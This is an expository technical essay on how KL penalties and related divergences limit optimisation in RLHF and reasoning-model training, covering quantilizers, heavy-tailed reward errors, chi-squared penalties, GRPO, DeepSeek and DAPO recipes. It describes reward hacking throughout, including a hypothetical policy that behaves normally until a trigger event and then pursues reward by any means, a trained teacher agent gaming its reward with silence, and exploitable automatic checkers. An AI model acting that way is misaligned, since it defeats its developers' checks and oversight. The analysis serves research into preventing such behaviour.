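In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimisation, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution that the designer considers reasonably safe, ranks the outputs by estimated utility, and samples at random from the top fraction q. No output becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which outputs are harmful or how wrong the utility estimate is.

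A KL limit does not cap the probability of disaster as tightly as a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a divergence of 6.9 nats from its base distribution. If one in a million of the base distribution's outputs is disastrous, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a disaster on each attempt. Another policy with the same divergence could have a 55 per cent chance.

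Best-of-n sampling is close to a quantilizer, because it multiplies any output's probability by at most n. RLHF allows much larger increases. At β = 0.05, which OpenAI used for its summaries in 2020, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by nearly 500 million.

The two proposals respond to a similar worry, but there is little sign that RLHF's penalty came from quantilizers. OpenAI's papers credit the penalty to Jaques's work or to one another. Gao and colleagues mention Taylor's paper once, in a list of ways to reduce overoptimisation. Cohen and colleagues call quantilization "closely related" to KL regularisation, and Laidlaw and colleagues list it as an alternative. All three papers appeared after the penalty was in use.

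A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on how safe its base distribution is. If one in a hundred of the base distribution's outputs is disastrous, a cap of 1,000 on the probability ratio would still let the quantilizer produce a disastrous output every time.

### Rare outputs with enormous errors

How well a KL limit protects against errors in the reward depends on how often large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as the true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference and almost no gain in utility. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure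 stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The proof works by moving a little probability onto outputs with huge errors. If errors average zero and an error larger than t has probability 1/t³, each policy in this table raises the average reward by more than 10 through errors alone.

| Errors the policy seeks | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | KL divergence (nats) |
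|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | One in a million | 10 per cent | 1.06 |
| Above 1,000 | One in a billion | 1 per cent | 0.15 |
| Above 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1 per cent | 0.02 |

As the errors get larger, the policy doesn't need to produce them as often, and the divergence approaches zero. The tilted distribution doesn't exist in this case, because its normalising sum Z is infinite for every β. The allowance for error in the inequality derived from robust control is infinite too.

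In Kappen's control problems, a very rare path with an enormous reward would have been worth pursuing, because the cost function was assumed to be correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model can assign an enormous reward by mistake, and the KL penalty works the same way in both cases.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result. In the last row of the table, 99.9 per cent of the policy's outputs still follow the reference, so if utility has light tails, the policy is about as good as the reference. The theorem is a serious objection to relying on the penalty for improvement, since a high score at a low divergence may come with no gain in utility. It shows that a KL limit allows unlimited harm only if the harm from rare outputs is also heavy-tailed.

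It is also unclear whether real reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A chatbot was so unlikely to produce the best one they found that raising its frequency to 1 per cent would take a divergence of 13.35 nats, and this would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, however, and future rewards may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. Capping the reward removes the problem, but a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

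They also prove that if utility and error are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true utility grow without limit. But the quality curves of Gao and colleagues fall, which suggests that independence fails in practice. Suppose, for example, that the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. Keeping only the highest-scoring outputs will then select mediocre ones, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality.

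A quantilizer keeps only outputs above a score threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that this also brings no improvement in the limit as the threshold rises, if the errors are independent of utility and have much heavier tails. The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds, but a very small q then loosens that cap without improving the outputs.

### The case for chi-squared divergence

Two groups proposed replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the probability ratio minus one:

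χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) [ P(y)/Q(y) − 1 ]

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so each use of an output made 1,000 times as probable adds only twice as much to KL as each use of one made about 32 times as probable. Under chi-squared, it adds about 32 times as much. Across the three policies in the table of rare errors, chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to 100,000 to a million, while KL falls towards zero.

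The χ² divergence also bounds the damage under a weaker assumption, that the true reward has a finite standard deviation under the reference policy. A policy's average true reward then differs from the reference policy's by at most that standard deviation times the square root of the χ² divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues build a theory of reward hacking on this property. They replace the control theorists' assumption of a correct cost with a much weaker one, that the proxy reward has a correlation c with the true reward on behaviour the reference produces. If G is the gain in proxy reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

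[ G − √( (1 − c²) χ² ) ] / c

in standard deviations of the true reward. With c = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy is certain to gain at least 0.375 in truth. A policy that gains only 0.5 has no such guarantee. The designer has to know c, or guess it, and a negative bound leaves the outcome open.

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose penalising differences in how often the trained policy and the reference policy visit each state. RLHF compares the two policies' actions, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step because the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. Its actions stayed close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The change makes no difference for a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, but it matters for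 systems that act over many steps.

They tested the penalties in five settings with five random seeds each. The table gives the median true reward in two of those settings; higher is better.

| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
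| Chi-squared between visited states and actions | −47.6 | Same as between actions |

In RLHF, both penalties prevented severe damage, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between KL runs. In glucose control, comparing states mattered much more than the choice of divergence, since a KL penalty on visited states and actions scored −48.9. The figures are for the best penalty coefficient in each case. Picking it required knowing the true reward, which a designer would not know.

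Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at the χ² divergence by studying learning from limited data. They ask how many comparisons between the reference model's responses an algorithm needs to learn a policy nearly as good as some target policy. For cautious algorithms, which rely less on rewards where evidence is thin, the number grows with the ratio of the target's probability to the reference's, averaged over the target's responses. This average equals one plus the χ² divergence. For standard RLHF and DPO, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, even if nobody wants that policy. Overoptimisation is then partly due to the algorithm, because a better one would learn more from the same comparisons.

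χPO changes one function in DPO so that it implicitly penalises a mixture of chi-squared and KL divergence. The method is provably robust to overoptimisation if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policies meet some conditions. A second proof shows that no algorithm can give the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

### A reference that only imitates safe behaviour

Changing the divergence doesn't help if the reference is unreliable. Todorov's passive dynamics described how the system actually behaved without control, whereas a language model's probabilities are predictions of what people would write. Cohen and colleagues argue that keeping a policy close to such a model may not keep it close to the people the model imitates.

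A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator that closely models trusted people, yet have a large divergence from the people themselves. Suppose that trusted people never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the action can't be ruled out. The divergence from the people's behaviour to the imitator's is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the trusted people, because the policy sometimes takes an action that they never take.

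Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen, and more to those with short descriptions. One explanation is that people behave normally. Another is that they behave normally until some event that has never occurred, and then pursue the reward by any means. Both fit the past data equally well, so the second also keeps some weight. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, this weight is about a millionth of the first explanation's. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues the reward by any means has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues afterwards.

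More training data would help very little, because the simplest event yet to occur provably grows more complex extremely slowly as experience accumulates. The argument assumes an agent that can find a harmful strategy with a near-maximal reward. It also assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run, so it is more a warning about a direction of progress than a prediction about current models.

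To see whether something similar happens in practice, the team trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the reference. The reward measured how positive the student's replies were. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a good strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything. The team instead built a network whose total divergence from the reference could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

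With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more replies. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. For the same reason, repeated sentences and carbon chains had added little to earlier KL penalties. GPT-3.5 compared conversations and rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time.

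In longer conversations, silence became more frequent at a total divergence of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10, although the divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. A divergence of 10 nats would correspond to a teacher who keeps answering with silence in one conversation in 22,000, and they doubt that this happens even that often in real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model of it. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, since silence is a simple behaviour regardless of whether it earns the most reward.

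Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the trusted people's behavior that remains plausible. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible explanations, a KL limit against this reference is at least as strict as one against the people themselves. The system sometimes has to wait for an answer, though requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute this reference, so they could not test it.

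## Training on automatically checked rewards: the penalty dropped, moved or kept

In mathematics and programming, a program can often set the reward without a reward model, by comparing the model's final number with the known solution or running the model's code on test cases. Developers have used such rewards to train reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. InstructGPT used the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, a reason that no longer applies when there is no reward model. Some teams dropped the penalty, while others kept it at a small fraction of its earlier strength. Several began to replace the reference model during training.

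### From the reward to the loss

Many of these recipes build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO usually relies on a value function, a network about as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

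and every token in the answer receives that advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 each, the correct ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. As in PPO, training then clips the ratio between the new policy and the one that wrote the answers.

In RLHF with PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward at each token, so it also enters the advantages. GRPO leaves the reward alone and puts the penalty directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The reason given in *DeepSeekMath* is practical: this keeps the calculation of the advantages simple. GRPO estimates the divergence at each token as

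ρ − log ρ − 1,  where ρ = π_ref / π

The penalty for each token is ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. Averaged over tokens sampled from the current policy, the penalty equals KL(π‖π_ref), because ρ averages to 1. Unlike the log ratio that Ziegler and colleagues used, it is never negative for a single token.

Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss also changes the gradient. Training raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled token according to a weight. A penalty in the reward adds β log ρ to the weight of the token it applies to, while a penalty in the loss adds β(ρ − 1), the coefficient given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

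| Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Weight, penalty in the reward | Weight, penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | −2.3β | −0.9β |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | −6.8β | −1.0β |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | +2.3β | +9β |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | +6.9β | +999β |

With the penalty in the loss, a token that has become more probable never gets a weight below −β, however far its probability has risen. A token that has become rare gets a very large positive weight the few times the policy samples it. Averaged over the policy's samples, these updates give the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), at each token. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes GRPO's penalty as typically a reverse KL. That is correct for the value the formula estimates, but not for its effect on training. Because the forward KL penalises forgetting and not novelty, GRPO's version is better suited to preserving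 earlier skills than to stopping a policy from exploiting its reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models, gives another argument for the move. Under PPO the penalties add up over an answer, which may discourage long answers. Suppose each token adds 0.01 nats and β is 0.05. An answer of 1,000 tokens then loses 0.5 in reward and an answer of 10,000 tokens loses 5, while a correct solution receives a reward of only 1. GRPO as first published averages the term over the tokens of each answer, so both answers lose 0.0005. This removes the obstacle to long reasoning, but the term then measures the average divergence per token, whereas Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

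### Four published recipes

*DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model, and it describes the penalty in PPO as the standard way to mitigate overoptimisation. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek switched to rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks because it had observed that learned reward models could be exploited in large-scale training, but it kept the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, dropped the penalty. A few months later, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, defended a very weak one.

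| Recipe | Source of the reward | β | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Learned reward model | 0.04 | Fine-tuned starting model; latest policy in an iterative version |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, reasoning stages | Rules and test cases | 0.001 | Latest policy, every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | Rules | None | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Rules and test cases | 0.0001 | Recent policy, when progress stalls |

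These coefficients apply to normalised advantages, so how strictly the penalty acts varies by question. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward difference of 1 into a difference of 2 when half the answers are correct, and about 4 when only one in 16 is. A fixed β therefore restrains the policy least on questions it nearly always gets right or wrong.

*DAPO* states that the public accounts of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 conceal key technical details. DeepSeek's paper now gives its KL coefficient and the schedule for resetting the reference model.

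### Dropping the penalty

The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics. They argue that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point, so they consider the KL penalty unnecessary. This is a good reason not to hold such a model near its old behaviour, but it doesn't show that every kind of divergence is harmless.

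The team's results also do not isolate the effect of dropping the penalty. The table shows scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as the team added one change after another.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in a batch | 42 |
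| + skipping questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

Removing the KL term is not one of the steps, so its contribution could be positive, negative or nil.

Some of these changes served purposes that earlier teams had given to the penalty. In 2019 one of its purposes was to act as an entropy bonus. The DAPO team saw entropy collapse in their first runs, where the sampled answers to some questions became nearly identical, so they changed the clipping. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, whereas a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Raising the limit to 1.28 let unlikely tokens gain more probability. The team also found gibberish and repeated words in very long answers, and they changed how much each token counts so that training would penalise these patterns properly. DAPO no longer uses a fixed reference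 model, but it still clips against the policy that wrote the answers, which changes during training.

*FIPO* (2026), which builds on DAPO, reports its team's earlier finding that reinforcement learning left the model's output distribution unchanged at more than 98 per cent of token positions. The claim of large divergence can still hold for long answers. If 2 per cent of the tokens in a 10,000-token answer each add one nat, the whole answer is 200 nats from the reference, although the average is only 0.02 nats per token.

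*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools while solving math problems, also omits the KL term and checks answers with rules. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without the term may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. The worry is reasonable given the gibberish of 2019, but the paper does not present it as a measured result.

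A further hope is that a model without a penalty will explore more and discover solutions that its starting version could not find. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, cite a theorem by Foster and colleagues that tempers this hope. The theorem concerns the KL-penalised objective. The number of samples needed to get close to the optimum grows at least in proportion to the smaller of two quantities:

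- the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any answer
- exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.001, the second quantity is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so only the first matters. If the starting model writes a solution once in a million attempts and the optimal policy writes it nearly every time, training needs on the order of a million samples to find it, and lowering β further does not reduce that number.

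In their own experiments, Yuan and Xie gave a 4-billion-parameter model the current position of a puzzle instead of the history of its moves. With the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model's score on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, rose from 2.5 to 76.1. So at least some failures to explore have causes that removing the KL penalty would not fix.

### Replacing the reference

Resetting the reference is a compromise between keeping a fixed reference and having none. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO in which each round resets the reference and retrains the reward model on the policy's new outputs, with 10 per cent of the data coming from earlier rounds. The reset had a clear justification there because the reward model had also learned from those new outputs.

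DeepSeek kept resetting the reference for *DeepSeek-R1*, although the reasoning stages had no reward model to retrain. DeepSeek said the resets were now meant to balance exploration with stability over thousands of steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained directly from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, went through 10,400 steps, with the reference reset every 400. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 itself also used loose clipping, with ε set to 10, so a token with a positive advantage could become 11 times as probable before clipping took effect.

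Liu and colleagues noticed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so they reset the reference policy when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The KL term may dominate even at β = 0.0001, because a sampled token whose probability has fallen ten-thousandfold from its value under the reference policy gets a weight of about 1 in the gradient, as large as a typical advantage.

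They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply, then recovered after a reset. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming over its starting version. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and the team sometimes changed the data, the reward or the number of samples at the same time. The recovery therefore shows that restarting helped, but not how much the new reference contributed.

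*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides a cleaner test, in RLHF, of whether resetting the reference to the current policy does more than weaken the penalty. In theory, i stages at coefficient β, with a reset between stages, have the same optimum as a single stage at β/i around the original reference. The paper compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i at stage i. The schedule beat a fixed β but did worse than the resets. According to the paper, a reset keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous stage, whereas a weaker penalty around the old reference does not. Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can therefore give different results when training stops short of it, as Ψ-learning and G-learning did with melodies in 2017.

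### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) keep the reference model fixed and weaken the penalty on selected tokens. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers and show its working, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum.

Most of the working is routine, but at a few points the model has to handle a digit beyond the length it was trained on, and it tends to treat the number as shorter than it is. Whenever it made a mistake at one of these points, the final answer was wrong. The pretrained model was also noticeably less certain there than elsewhere. The researchers call the tokens at these points critical tokens. An ordinary KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the pretrained model on these tokens, where the policy needs to change.

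Their remedy multiplies each token's log ratio by Jᵏ, where

J = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the pretrained model's distribution at that token, and H_max is the largest value H could have. J is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. If it splits its probability evenly between two of 16 possible tokens, J is 0.75. At k = 10, the penalty there would be about 6 per cent of its normal size, while the full penalty would apply wherever J is 1.

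The team took a model that had learned seven-digit addition and fine-tuned it on eight-digit numbers. The model did significantly better with the weighted penalty than with the ordinary one, and the gain held over a wide range of k. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at a critical token often returned to its initial value.

Despite the paper's title, the method ignores the penalty only where the pretrained model is uncertain. The paper compares this method with the ordinary penalty, so it's unclear whether removing the penalty entirely would have worked as well. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting doesn't address overconfidence. If the pretrained model is confident and wrong, the penalty still applies in full and discourages correcting the mistake. The 98 per cent figure in *FIPO* suggests that useful changes are concentrated on a small share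 of tokens in larger models too, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model was uncertain about those tokens.

### Stability and variety

Liu and colleagues respond to those who removed the penalty because reasoning models naturally diverge from their starting model. They argue that this reasoning often applies to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their own starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, an ability that training could damage.

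The team compared four training runs. Entropy dropped sharply early in the run that had no penalty or other remedy. A penalty with β = 0.0001, DAPO's clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the drop, to varying degrees. The team combined the penalty with DAPO's clipping.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a more severe failure, in which GRPO with β = 0 and a reward only at the end of each sequence collapsed, and its error rose during training. Training was more stable with β = 0.04. But these models were trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained behaviour to preserve. The penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the latest data, so it controlled the size of updates, much as TRPO does. The result is evidence for a moving reference and has little bearing on whether to keep a fixed one.

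Zhang likewise uses only the policy that generated the data. This also deals with a problem in large systems, where the generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even when both use the same model weights.

### Keeping earlier skills and safety training

The NVIDIA team's argument resembles the one Jaques made in 2017, when a frozen copy of a melody model supplied everything her rules left out. In both cases the penalty is worth having because the reference contains something valuable. DeepSeek took the opposite view of its reference when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

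Such freedom also had drawbacks in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples and then added a reward for the share of words in the right language, accepting slightly lower performance. It did not strengthen the KL penalty to fix these problems.

In 2017, Jaques measured divergence on melodies, which were also what she wanted to preserve. But a team that trains a model on mathematics may also want it to keep its skill at translation or conversation, and a penalty measured on mathematics answers protects those skills only indirectly. InstructGPT had the same problem, and mixing in pretraining text worked better than raising β.

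An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* also supports mixing training data. It continued the pretraining of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning or a KL penalty. After training on code, the model solved 25.0 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Further training on mathematics cut this to 12.2 per cent. A model trained on code and mathematics together scored 29.3 per cent.

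The same limit applies to safety training. If training on mathematics lowers the rate at which a model refuses a harmful request from 99 to 50 per cent, that drop does not change the KL term unless the training questions include such requests. Even then, the penalty can protect refusals directly only if the reference still refuses those requests. Resetting the reference weakens this protection, because the new reference can be a policy that has already lost some refusals.

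The final reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* mixed reasoning problems with general requests. DeepSeek trained for safety directly in this stage, using a reward model it had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

### Checkers can be wrong too

An automatically checked reward can still be flawed when training drops the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues introduce checkable rewards as free of the vulnerabilities of learned reward models, but later list "overfitting to spurious reward signals" among the problems their KL penalty reduces.

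An automatic checker tests something narrower than good reasoning. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess earns the full reward between 12.5 and 25 per cent of the time. Some of its test cases for programs came from code written by another language model. DeepSeek used correct and incorrect solutions to filter these tests, but a faulty program can still pass a finite set of them. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

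Automatic checkers can also mark correct answers wrong. The DAPO team had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number, because a program can misread a complicated formula. In the NVIDIA experiments, the starting model failed even easy arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. Some of the 54.8-point gain on logic puzzles must therefore come from learning the format.

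The penalties remaining in these recipes would do little to stop a policy from exploiting such faults. Even if the penalty were part of the reward, a divergence of 100 nats would subtract only 0.1 at β = 0.001 and 0.01 at β = 0.0001, while an answer that the checker accepts receives 1. Averaging over tokens makes the deduction even smaller. When the NVIDIA model began to repeat its answers without stopping, the team added a penalty for responses that did not end properly, much as Jaques and colleagues had repaired their reward for molecules.

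DeepSeek needed learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. It kept most of the settings from the earlier stage but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.
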